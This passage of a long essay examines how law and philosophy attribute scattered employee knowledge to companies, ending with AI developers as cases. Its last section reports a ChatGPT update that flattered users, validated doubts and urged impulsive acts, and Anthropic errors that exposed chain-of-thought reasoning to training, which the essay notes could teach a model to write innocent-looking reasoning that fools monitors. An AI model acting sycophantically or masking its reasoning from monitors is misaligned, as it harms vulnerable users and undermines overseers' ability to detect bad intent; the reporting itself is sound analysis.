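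In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the legal scholar Elise Bant values these provisions mainly for prevention, because they have led companies and regulators to take seriously the duty to adopt systems that promote compliance. Prosecutors have rarely relied on them in court. Bant argues that the identification doctrine cannot deal with knowledge dispersed among many employees below board level, or with automated processes in which people play little part. She proposes treating a company's systems as showing its state of mind.

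### Two bankers in Australia

Civil courts in Australia have been cautious about combining what different employees know. *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016) arose from a property deal the bank had helped finance. Two bank officers had each dealt with part of the business, and each knew things the other did not. The trial judge combined their knowledge and found that the bank had acted unconscionably, which in Australian law means seriously against good conscience.

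The Full Court of the Federal Court reversed this decision. Neither officer had behaved unconscionably, and neither had a duty to tell the other what he knew. The judges found it difficult to see how two people's innocent conduct could become the bank's unconscionable conduct just because a court had combined what they knew. This is similar to Judge Tatel's objection to establishing guilt by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

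The judges in *Kojic* left open the possibility that a company's knowledge can come from more than one person. In *Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties* (1995), Australia's highest court had considered a company that sold a shop without telling the buyers that it had given the tenant financial incentives to sign the lease. The court said that dividing one transaction among several officers does not free a company from responsibility for what each of them knows. The two decisions are compatible if people working on the same transaction are expected to talk to one another. In *Kojic*, the bank had not given its officers a joint task, and nobody showed that it had deliberately kept them apart.

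### Germany's duty to organize knowledge

German civil law starts from what a company should have done with its information. German courts developed this approach in disputes over land sales, where a seller who knows of a serious hidden defect must disclose it.

In December 1989, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, gave its first leading ruling on this question. A town had sold a property with a defect that one of its officials had known about, and it argued that the people who handled the sale had not known. The court held that the official's knowledge could still count as the town's, even if he had taken no part in the sale or had left office. It reasoned that towns keep files on such matters, and that someone who buys from a town should be no worse off than someone who buys from an individual, whose knowledge is not split among several people.

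In February 1996 the court applied this principle to a company that had sold contaminated land, and set out what an orderly business must do. Staff must record information if they can see at the time that it is likely to matter later. They must pass it on to colleagues who will clearly need it. People about to make a deal must check the company's records if they have reason to look and the search is reasonable. If the company fails to do these things, the court treats it as knowing what it would have known had it done them.

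The comparison with an individual also limits the rule. People forget things, and a buyer should not be better off because the seller is a company with an archive. The court therefore said that a company does not have to keep every fact forever or search all its files before every sale. The more important the information, the longer it must remain available. The court warned that without these limits, a company would have to answer for more knowledge than any human could hold.

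German law differs from the rule Judge Bownes approved in the Bank of New England case, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. German law leaves out facts that an orderly business would have had no reason to record or share, but it can include facts that no current employee knows if they are in a file that someone should have checked. German law also differs from Hiller and Randall's theory of group knowledge. On their account, a police department with a broken computer does not know where the missing boy is, whereas a German court would ask whether the department should have had a working computer.

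At the coatings firm, the result would depend on B's fact, that customers use ovens. An orderly manufacturer records what is in its products and what its chemists learn about the ingredients. It is less certain to record B's fact, but a business that sells coatings has good reason to know how people apply them. A German court might well conclude that someone should have brought the three facts together before the firm sold the product. The firm would then have to answer to its customers as if it had known.

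The comparison with one person is less decisive than it sounds, because no real person who had done the work of a thousand employees would remember it all. The 1996 ruling is more convincing as a rule about risk. A company gets the benefits of dividing up its work and can design its files and meetings so that facts reach the right people, while its customers have neither those benefits nor that control.

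### No mosaic of guilt

German courts stop combining employees' knowledge when a claim accuses a company of deliberate wrongdoing. Under section 826 of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must pay compensation. In June 2016, in a case about an investment prospectus, the Federal Court of Justice held that a company is liable under this section only if one of its senior representatives personally meets all the requirements. A court cannot assemble the company's intent like a "mosaic" from pieces of knowledge held by different employees. Whether conduct is immoral depends partly on what the person doing it knows and wants, and combining information from several departments does not establish what anyone wanted.

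This limit became important after Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The court first ruled on the scandal in May 2020, in the case of a man who had bought a used Volkswagen Sharan for €31,490 in 2014. It held that Volkswagen had harmed him intentionally and immorally, and that he could return the car for a refund, less an amount for the miles he had driven.

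The court reached this result without adding together what different employees knew. Using illegal software in millions of cars for years was a basic strategic decision, so the people in charge of engine development had presumably made or approved it. Volkswagen could find out who they were but a car buyer could not, so the court expected the company to explain who had decided what. When it did not do so adequately, the court accepted that senior people had known. Judge Posner had reasoned similarly in his hypothetical about General Motors and a million imaginary SUVs, but the German court went further by counting the company's silence against it.

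Audi, which belongs to the Volkswagen group, sold cars with an engine that Volkswagen had developed. In March 2021 the court set aside a judgment against Audi because the lower court had not properly established that any senior representative of Audi knew about the software. What people at Volkswagen knew did not automatically count as Audi's knowledge. In November 2021, however, the court upheld other judgments against Audi because the lower court had found that at least one of the people at Audi who decided to use the engine knew about the software.

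Requiring companies to explain themselves makes the single-person rule less favorable to them, but it does not help a claimant when no single person knew of the hazard. If an honest investigation at the coatings firm showed that A, B and C had never spoken, the firm would have met the requirement, and a claim for intentional harm would fail.

### Conduct, notice and guilt

The rules differ in what they allow a court to combine, and this largely determines how they would treat A, B and C:

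| Rule | What a court can combine | Must one person be guilty? | Could it reach the coatings firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, corporate manslaughter | Failings in how the organization is run | No | Yes, if someone died and the failings were gross |
| Britain, senior-manager rule | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Canada, crimes of negligence | Acts and omissions of several people | No | Perhaps, if senior officers also fell well short |
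| Australia, crimes of negligence | Conduct of any number of people | No | Yes, if the failings were serious enough |
| Australia, corporate culture | Practices and attitudes | No | Only with evidence of a culture of non-compliance |
| Germany, knowledge of defects | Information that an orderly business would have brought together | No | Probably |
| Germany, intentional immoral harm | Nothing | Yes | No |

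Conduct is the easiest of these things to combine across employees in a criminal case. If three people each turn off one of three safety systems, together they have removed all the protection, whatever they were thinking. Negligence also requires no guilty thought, so a court does not have to invent one for the company. But a negligence conviction may understate what happened if managers understood a danger and hid it, because it finds only that they organized safety badly.

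In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, a court can combine what several people know to find that a company had notice, without condemning any of them. Someone has to pay for the contaminated land, and it seems fairer that the company whose files recorded the contamination should. But notice and guilt are not always easy to separate. The buyers in the German land cases claimed fraudulent concealment, which sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. German courts accept combined knowledge for such claims but reject it under section 826. Although the distinction is a fine one for a company that has to pay either way, it is defensible if concealment in a contract mainly concerns what the buyer was entitled to be told, while section 826 condemns the defendant's motives and methods.

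Judging how a firm is organized also gives firms less reason to stay ignorant, because a failure to collect or share information can itself be the fault. A ferry company could not protect itself under the 2007 Act by refusing to keep records of open-door sailings. But this approach makes hindsight more dangerous. After an accident, it is much easier to describe the meeting or form that would have brought the decisive facts together than to show that a careful company would have thought of it beforehand. Evidence about how other firms work can help show this, but at the ferry trial, the captains' failure to see the danger became a reason to think that it had not been obvious.

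## Tests for when a firm should be blamed for what it never put together

A statute that punishes bad organization can apply to the coatings firm without anyone deciding what the firm knew. But many serious offenses still require knowledge. Legal scholars have proposed several tests for corporate knowledge that are less strict than requiring one employee who knew of the hazard, but stricter than adding together everything that employees know.

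### The missing step in the collective knowledge doctrine

Suppose two tellers at different branches of a bank each hand $5,500 in cash to the same customer. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000. Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, uses this example to show that judges apply a broader version of the collective knowledge doctrine than the one they state. In the stated version, the bank knows whatever any of its employees knows. It therefore knows about both payments and the reporting rule, but not that it had to file a report. Someone would still have to notice that the customer was the same, add the two sums and compare the total with the limit. When judges apply the doctrine, they make these inferences for the bank without saying so.

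Under the stated version, a court would not convict the coatings firm of knowingly endangering anyone, because "customers are in danger" is not among the facts that A, B and C know. Under the applied version it would, but that version sets no limit on which inferences to attribute to the firm. Any set of facts has infinitely many consequences, and no company could work them all out. A federal court in Pennsylvania warned in 1992 that attributing everything every employee knows to the company "would likely paralyze a corporation". Diamantis concludes that courts need a rule about which inferences to attribute.

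### Effort and obviousness

His own rule depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would cost the company to design, install and run a system that collects the facts from its employees and lets one of them draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the share of similar companies that already have such a system. If the effort is small and the conclusion obvious, the company counts as knowing it.

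Suppose a program that checks ingredients against sales reports and laboratory notes costs $20,000 a year, and 45 of the 50 comparable coatings makers use one. The firm would count as knowing of the danger, even though A, B and C never spoke to one another. If the program cost $5 million and only 3 of the 50 used one, the firm would count as ignorant.

Diamantis leaves the exact cutoffs to courts and legislators but insists that they be stricter than those for negligence. A reasonable company might have to do what a bare majority of its peers do, at moderate expense. He would have a court find that a company knew something only if a large majority of its peers took the step in question and it required very little effort. If 28 of the 50 coatings makers had the program, the firm might be negligent for not having it, but it would not count as having known of the gas. He quotes the legal scholar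 Warren Seavey, who argued that if the law charged people with everything they could have learned through reasonable effort, someone who had been too lazy to finish medical school would have the liabilities of a doctor for life.

Diamantis's main argument for the test is deterrence. A rational company weighs the gain from an offense against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Scholars usually discuss the size, but Diamantis points out that the law can also change the chance, at little cost, by changing what prosecutors have to prove.

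Diamantis argues that requiring one knowing employee rewards companies for leaving facts scattered. Attributing every employee's knowledge to the company instead leads it to buy information systems that cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose a system costs $2 million a year and would prevent harm worth $500,000. If the company otherwise faces a 30% chance of a $10 million fine, it will buy the system to avoid an expected loss of $3 million, leaving society $1.5 million worse off. Diamantis thinks such waste is a real danger, and notes that JPMorgan alone had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents.

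Under his test, companies would have a reason to buy cheap, common systems but not extravagant ones. As software improved and combining records became cheaper, companies would count as knowing more. Regulators could also push an industry to adopt better practices, which would make more conclusions obvious. He admits nobody has enough data to calculate the ideal level of compliance. Trials would cost more, because both sides would need experts on information systems, and companies would find it harder to predict the result.

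Like the collective knowledge doctrine, the test gives a firm no incentive to gather new facts. It also measures effort by the company's own circumstances. Diamantis compares a company with poor compliance systems and inexperienced staff to a beginner in mathematics, who has to work harder to solve a problem. But that company would count as knowing less than a well-run competitor because it had neglected its systems. A court could avoid this by asking how much work a well-run company of the same size would have needed to do, though that would bring the test closer to ordinary negligence.

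Obviousness raises a similar problem. If no coatings maker compares its records, no firm in the industry counts as knowing what a comparison would have shown. A court in a negligence suit can find an entire industry careless, but this test has no equivalent, so firms in the most careless industries would have the strongest defense.

### Knowledge or negligence

Diamantis defends his test as a test of knowledge by comparing it with a medical malpractice trial. Jurors cannot see into a surgeon's mind, so if she denies having realized that a wound was infected, other surgeons testify about how easily she could have realized it and whether they would have. Her denial is harder to believe the more obvious the conclusion was.

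In the surgeon's case, however, this testimony is evidence that she did draw the conclusion. She could rebut it by proving that she was distracted and never thought about the wound. At the coatings firm, everyone agrees that nobody drew the conclusion. The firm would still be convicted under the test, so effort and obviousness cannot be serving there as evidence of what someone thought.

He also replies that criminal law already treats some people as knowing what they do not know. Willful blindness is the usual example. In his view, a state of mind can satisfy the law if it is as culpable as knowledge, even if it is not knowledge in the philosopher's sense. The dispute then becomes whether failing to install a cheap and common program is as bad as knowingly selling a poisonous coating. It seems less bad. A firm without a $20,000 safeguard that nearly all its competitors have may well be grossly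 negligent, and a legislature can punish that as gross negligence. The test is easier to accept in civil cases, where it would work much like the German duty to organize information.

### Managers who keep facts apart

*Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* (Sarch, 2024) makes a narrower proposal, which would let courts combine what employees know only if senior managers had culpably interfered with the flow of information. The university press release on the article, *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes* (Gould, 2024), gives the example of a company that sends a false report to a regulator. No employee knows that the report is false, but several know facts that together would show that it is false, and someone has deliberately stopped them from sharing these facts in reasonable ways.

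The prosecution would have to prove that the employees' fragments of knowledge added up to the knowledge the offense requires, that senior managers had kept the fragments apart, and that they had done so to escape the law. A company that divided the knowledge on purpose could then no longer use the division as a defense. Sarch prefers this approach to extending the liability of individual managers, because the English offenses of encouraging or assisting crime are already very broad.

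Sarch thinks English courts could adopt the rule without new legislation. The 2023 Act that made companies answerable for their senior managers' economic crimes was meant to stop companies escaping liability, and he argues that courts could interpret it in light of that purpose. But the Act requires a senior manager to have committed the offense, and a manager who has arranged for nobody to know enough may not have done so. He therefore suggests that prosecutors bring a test case.

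The original coatings firm would be innocent under this rule, because nobody interfered. So would a firm whose executives thought a link between the laboratory and the sales office was too expensive. The firm would be guilty if a director had banned the chemists from talking to the sales staff for fear of what they might discover together.

This result seems right, but it is less clear that the director's act amounts to knowledge of the gas. Suppose he had only a general worry about liability, and his ban hid a deadly gas at one firm and an error in shipping paperwork at another. His act is the same in both cases, yet the rule would treat one company as having knowingly poisoned people and the other as guilty of a minor offense. A separate crime of obstructing safety information would describe his fault better, although its penalty might look too small after a death. A defender of the rule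 could answer that people who choose not to look should be responsible for whatever was there, though ordinary willful blindness does not go that far.

Proof is also difficult, because companies have good reasons to keep some information separate, such as protecting patients' privacy or preventing insider trading. A prosecutor would have to show that a barrier served to evade the law, and a careful manager can usually record a legitimate reason for it. The rule would cover the clearest cases but not those in which information became scattered as the company grew.

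### Reading a company's mind from its systems

On Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", a company thinks through its systems, policies and practices, so a court can learn what the company intended and knew by examining how those work instead of looking for knowledge in employees' heads. She builds on the observation that people use maps, recipes and notes to help them remember and decide. A company has no natural memory, so it has to rely on such aids.

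She illustrates this with a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake and must know some things about flour and eggs, and we can tell this without asking what the cook is thinking. If the first few attempts produce pancakes, the cook has probably made a mistake. But if the cook keeps following the same steps and starts charging for the pancakes, the system is one for making pancakes, even if the recipe is still labelled a cake recipe.

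For the same reason, Bant gives more weight to what a company does than to its official policies. Evidence of a system might include staff training, sales scripts, bonuses and how the company handles complaints. She is suspicious of companies that blame harm on a "systems error". If a system worked as the company set it up, the company meant to act as it did. It can claim a mistake only if some part of the system failed. Her method would add to the existing rules, so a decision by the board would still count as the company's decision. It would also apply to automated processes that involve no employee.

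The coatings firm's purchasing, sales and laboratory routines show that it meant to sell the product, and may also show that it knew what the product contained. But no routine depended on knowing that customers were in danger, and the firm would have run the same way if the additive had been harmless. On this evidence, the firm did not know of the hazard.

The result could change if customers complained. Suppose a few write in every month about headaches, and whichever clerk opens each letter sends a refund and files it. No clerk sees enough letters to notice a pattern. Bant says a company can show foresight of a risk if its system repeatedly causes harm and it takes no steps to audit or correct the system. If continuing to use the system was also unreasonable, the company was reckless. The firm could therefore be reckless without any reckless employee, which Justice Cowin held was impossible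 in the Massachusetts nursing home case.

Bant distinguishes this from aggregation because she does not add up the contents of employees' minds. But her account still needs a source for the firm's foresight. If each clerk has seen one letter and nobody has counted them, the refund routine shows that the firm did not look for a pattern, but not that it saw one. A system is good evidence of what a company was trying to do and what it needed to know to do it, but much weaker evidence that the company knew of a danger it could ignore without affecting its work.

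Her treatment of intention has a related difficulty. She would allow a court to find that a company intended a result if its system was apt to produce that result and usually did. A sawmill always produces sawdust, but few people would say it runs in order to produce it. More accurately, the mill's owners know about the sawdust and accept it.

Australian courts already examine systems in this way under consumer laws that prohibit unconscionable "systems of conduct". A prominent case concerned Captain Cook College, which enrolled people in online courses paid for with government loans. In 2015 the college weakened two checks that had protected people from unscrupulous recruiters: phoning new students to confirm that they wanted to enroll, and automatically withdrawing those who never took part. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia dismissed the college's appeal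 against a finding that its conduct was unconscionable. The case suits Bant's approach, because the changes to the enrollment process reveal a good deal about what the college wanted. But executives made those changes knowing what the checks were for, so the case did not test what courts can infer from a system about a danger that nobody had seen.

The three proposals disagree most when the facts of the coatings case change slightly:

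| What happened at the coatings firm | Diamantis | Sarch | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the records, and few similar firms do | Did not know | Did not know | Did not know |
| Nobody compared the records, though nearly all similar firms do so cheaply | Knew | Did not know | Probably did not know |
| A director kept departments apart to avoid liability | Depends on cost and on similar firms | Knew | Probably at least reckless |
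| Clerks refunded complaints for years without investigating | Depends on cost and on similar firms | Did not know | Probably reckless |

### When ignorance is no excuse

A court might have good reasons to punish a firm that does not deserve moral blame. To decide whether someone deserves blame in such cases, philosophers usually ask when ignorance is an excuse. A host who sweetens a guest's tea from a bowl that a stranger has secretly filled with arsenic is not at fault for the guest's death. On a widely held view, ignorance is no excuse when it results from an earlier fault, which the philosopher Holly Smith called a "benighting act". In her example, a doctor damages a baby's eyes with a treatment that a medical journal had recently shown to be dangerous. He did not know about the danger because he had not read the journal, as he should have.

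At the coatings firm, the earlier fault would lie in how someone organized the work. Perhaps a director ended a monthly meeting where the chemists heard how customers applied the products. If he understood what the meeting was for, ending it was like leaving the journal unread, and the firm's later ignorance is a poor excuse. Or the firm may have grown from ten people who ate lunch together to four hundred in three buildings, without anyone noticing that it had relied on those lunches to catch hazards. In that case, it is hard to find a point at which anyone did something wrong.

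Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, set a stricter test. They hold that people are blameworthy for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from an earlier fault that was committed knowingly or that traces back to one that was. Very few ignorant people would be blameworthy on this view, and hardly any firms. Critics reply that people can be at fault simply for failing to think of something important, as when someone forgets a child in a hot car.

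This reply suits organizations well. Säde Hormio, who works on collective ignorance, has argued that an organization's design can by itself create ignorance among its members, and that the organization itself sometimes commits the act that makes the ignorance culpable. No individual needs to have shown ill will or indifference. If she is right, the growing firm may be to blame for not replacing its lunches, even if no manager is.

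A company also has less excuse in one respect than the doctor who missed an article, because it kept the same arrangement throughout and could have changed it on any working day. And because it outlives its managers, it can answer for a reorganization by someone who retired years ago. But the current shareholders and staff, among others who end up paying a fine, may have had nothing to do with that reorganization.

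All this assumes that it makes sense to blame a company. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that companies can be moral agents even though they are not conscious. Stephanie Collins finds comparisons between organizations and complicated robots puzzling, since nobody blames a robot. She thinks that blame requires a kind of moral self-awareness, which an organization can have through its members. On her view, it would presumably matter whether someone at the coatings firm, such as a safety director, could have recognized the missing comparison as the firm's failure, and most firms of any size have such a person.

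Even if the firm is to blame, it matters what for. A firm is to blame for knowingly endangering customers if it had concluded that the coating was dangerous and sold it anyway. Some accounts of group knowledge count a warning that nobody read, and on those accounts a working computer might have reached that conclusion for the firm. A firm may be reckless even if its managers had never heard of the gas, if they realized that nobody compared ingredients with uses and that something dangerous could get through, but carried on. If the matter never occurred to anyone, though a careful manufacturer would have thought of it, the firm is at most to blame for failing to find out, and the original coatings firm could be guilty of no more than this.

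Failing to find out can be very serious, as it was on the ferries. But the fault lies in how the firm organized its work, and it would have been the same if the additive had turned out to be harmless. A competitor may have the same three departments, equally out of touch with each other, and happen to use a harmless additive. Both firms took the same risk without realizing it. Calling only one of them a knowing wrongdoer suggests that they differ in character, when they differ only in what their additives do.

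### What people say about groups

Diamantis thinks punishment should match ordinary intuitions about what companies know, and cites psychological evidence that people naturally treat close-knit groups as single agents. Philosophers similarly appeal to everyday speech. *Groups that Fly Blind* gives the example of saying that British Petroleum knows of a fault in a blowout preventer, a safety device on an oil well. But such a sentence could be shorthand for what some engineers know, so researchers have tried to test what people mean.

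The best-known experiments adapt one from 2003, in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good. Michael and Szigeti (2018) tested this with groups in *The Group Knobe Effect*. Some participants read that a company's research department had proposed a profitable program that would also harm the environment. The board replied that it cared only about profit and went ahead. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". All participants then rated, on a scale from 0 to 8, how far they agreed that the board had harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

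The researchers then changed the story to check whether people were really thinking about the individual directors. In one version, every director had personally opposed the program. Another added a named chairman who announced the decision. The last replaced the board with a fictitious corporation, ACME Inc.

| Who acted | Participants | Harm was intentional (mean) | Help was intentional (mean) |
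|---|---|---|---|
| A board that cares only about profit | 65 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| A board whose members all opposed the program | 102 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a named chairman | 103 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| ACME Inc. | 206 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Even when every director had opposed the program, 76% of participants who read about harm said the board had caused it intentionally. Participants gave ACME an average of 7.1 out of 8 for blame when it harmed the environment, but only 4.1 for praise when it helped.

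In a larger experiment, 411 people read a story in which three named directors had either supported or opposed the program. Participants gave the individual directors less blame or praise if they had opposed it, 5.2 on average against 5.9. The board's ratings hardly changed, averaging 6.2 in both cases. Michael and Szigeti conclude that people do not simply add up what the members deserve. However, 5.2 is surprisingly high for directors who had tried to stop the program and whose views had no place in the board's procedure. Some participants may not have fully accepted that part of the story.

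These experiments support the idea that people can attribute an intention to a group without attributing it to the members. They provide much less evidence about how people judge a group when the facts are scattered, because no participant had to judge a company like the coatings firm, where the information existed only in pieces. In the board stories, the research department had told the directors what the program would do, and in the ACME story the data had suggested it.

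Later researchers replicated two of the studies and extended them to knowledge and belief. People were again more willing to say that a group knew about a side effect when it was harmful. The researchers also found that people differ widely over whether a group is an agent in its own right. The asymmetry is a problem for anyone who wants the law to follow ordinary intuitions, because whether a board knew what its program would do should depend on what it had learned, not on whether the effect was good or bad.

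Other psychologists have found that people attribute more of a mind to groups that seem tightly knit. In one experiment, 62 people read about student clubs whose members either lived and worked together or were scattered around a city. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the close-knit clubs 4.5 for having a mind of their own, compared with 3.2 for the scattered ones. They also rated the close-knit clubs more responsible for their collective actions, at 5.2 compared with 3.9. If the same is true of companies, people may be less inclined to attribute a mind to a firm whose departments barely communicate, which is when the question of collective knowledge arises.

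Michael and Szigeti acknowledge that ordinary people may be wrong about groups. They argue more modestly that philosophers who deny group responsibility should explain why so many people believe in it. The findings suggest that jurors will not find it strange to hear that a company knew something. They also give judges a reason to word the question carefully, because jurors in a case about the coating would be considering a harmful effect, and people are readiest to say that a group knew about an effect when it is harmful.

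## How knowledge of risk is spread across an AI developer's teams and systems

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, provide real cases, unlike the coatings firm and the boards in the psychologists' experiments, which were imaginary. Some of them have published long accounts of how they test their models and what they missed. They are also a hard test for theories of corporate knowledge, because much of their evidence about risk is in logs that no employee has read.

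### Who learns what

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and the engineers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The engineers know what they are rewarding, but they can't tell from the rewards alone what the finished model will be like to talk to.

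Teams at an AI developer test a new model in different ways. Evaluators run it on fixed sets of questions and check whether it would help a malicious user do harm. Experienced staff chat with it and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. Product staff give the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, then look at their ratings and how they use it. For the most powerful models, specialists also test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to break its safeguards.

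After release, investigators search conversations for abuse, but they find only the kinds they look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Executives sometimes hear things that no team has reported. In March 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

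Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses many of the same sources and some others. Its February 2026 risk report listed automated monitoring of its coding agent, checks on proposed changes to its code, security monitoring, reports from outside users, and what its own staff notice when they use the models at work. An internal Stress-Testing Team can read passages that the company removes from its public risk reports. The board has less direct access to the raw evidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

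Each of these people could do their job well and still miss what another has seen. An evaluator with excellent test scores has no reason to read the chief executive's email. But this division of labor doesn't show that scattered knowledge caused any particular failure. In the best-documented failure, much of the evidence reached the people who made the decision.

### The update that flattered its users

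On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with a new version. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become absurdly sycophantic. It told people they were geniuses, and when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

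The engineers had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This seems similar to the coatings example, except that OpenAI combined the changes in a single model and tested it before release.

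Staff had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Users in the A/B test liked one of these most, a version that staff called HH. The evidence about HH before its release was as follows:

| Source of evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good results |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily |
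| Hands-on testers | Something about the model felt off |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Nothing about HH, because this work was not yet part of the launch process |
| A test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process had no such test |

OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy even though it had instructed the model in its guidelines not to be sycophantic and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on a test and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

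The two accounts differ on what the hands-on testers reported. OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and that some said the model felt slightly off. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

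Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but passed on only a vaguer complaint. A specific warning would then have lost its detail as it moved up the company, much as the engineers' findings did before the *Challenger* launch. Alternatively, everyone involved may have known what the team meant, and the post-mortem may describe a formal procedure in which nobody had recorded the concern. The published evidence does not show which happened.

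In either case, the people who decided on the launch knew that the testers had doubts. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision. In hidden-profile experiments, the decisive fact often goes unmentioned, whereas at OpenAI the testers' doubts were raised and the company gave more weight to the good results.

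OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. The first change gives the testers' judgment more weight, and the second fills the gap in the tests. Neither is mainly meant to move information between teams, which suggests that OpenAI did not think scattered information was the main problem.

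### Whether anyone at OpenAI knew

Whether employees' knowledge must be combined to show that OpenAI knew of a hazard depends on what it is supposed to have known. If the employees who spoke to the Times are right, several people knew that HH, a version of ChatGPT, was sycophantic. Judging ChatGPT's tone was their job, so under respondeat superior, the American rule, OpenAI knew it too, and their knowledge doesn't need to be combined. Under the English identification doctrine, OpenAI's knowledge would depend on whether anyone senior enough to count as the company had heard more than that the model felt off.

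The evidence that the chatbot's flattery would harm some people was more scattered than the evidence that it flattered them. In late 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Executives had received the strange emails in March. Product staff knew that HH brought people back more often, and the Model Behavior team thought it was too validating. Someone with all four pieces of information might well have worried that HH would draw vulnerable people into long, unhealthy conversations.

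Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI only later "started to put the puzzle pieces together." This is the closest documented case at an AI developer to that of A, B and C, but the two are only partly similar. One of the pieces they list is the April episode itself, which nobody could have known about before the release. The others did not entail that HH was dangerous, because heavy users might have been unhappy to begin with, and a few odd emails are normal for a product with hundreds of millions of users. These pieces were more like the four teams' weak signs. No source reports that anyone tried to combine them before the release, or how worrying they would have been together.

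Some employees had understood the general danger long before. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account is evidence that an employee foresaw a kind of harm, but not that anyone had connected it with HH.

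Whether OpenAI knew of the hazard is much easier to answer for the period after the rollback. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, because an even earlier one would have been worse at math, science and coding. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The chief executive therefore knew that the restored version was also too sycophantic, though less so, and his knowledge would count as the company's even under the strict English rule. In August, OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, but it did not establish which version each person had been using.

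Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI employees reportedly saw the attacker's use of ChatGPT and debated how dangerous it was. If so, the same people had the relevant facts and had considered the danger, and a court would not need the collective knowledge doctrine to attribute their knowledge to the company. The court would still have to decide what they knew. An employee who considers an attack possible but unlikely does not know that it will happen, though ignoring the possibility might be reckless. The argument is about the employees' judgment and what they should have done, as it was with the memos about the ferry's bow doors.

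### Mistakes that nobody at Anthropic noticed

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are mostly about errors that went unnoticed for months. One concerned the chain of thought that Claude writes before it answers, which the company's monitors check for signs of bad intentions. If training also scores the chain of thought, a model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is going to do, so Anthropic tries to hide the reasoning from the process that assigns rewards.

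Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April about the model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to this process. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood points out that a different error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process when it noticed that error. The brokerage site Webull reported that, for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said the leak affected at least 2.7% of training episodes and that new controls should bring it below 0.1%.

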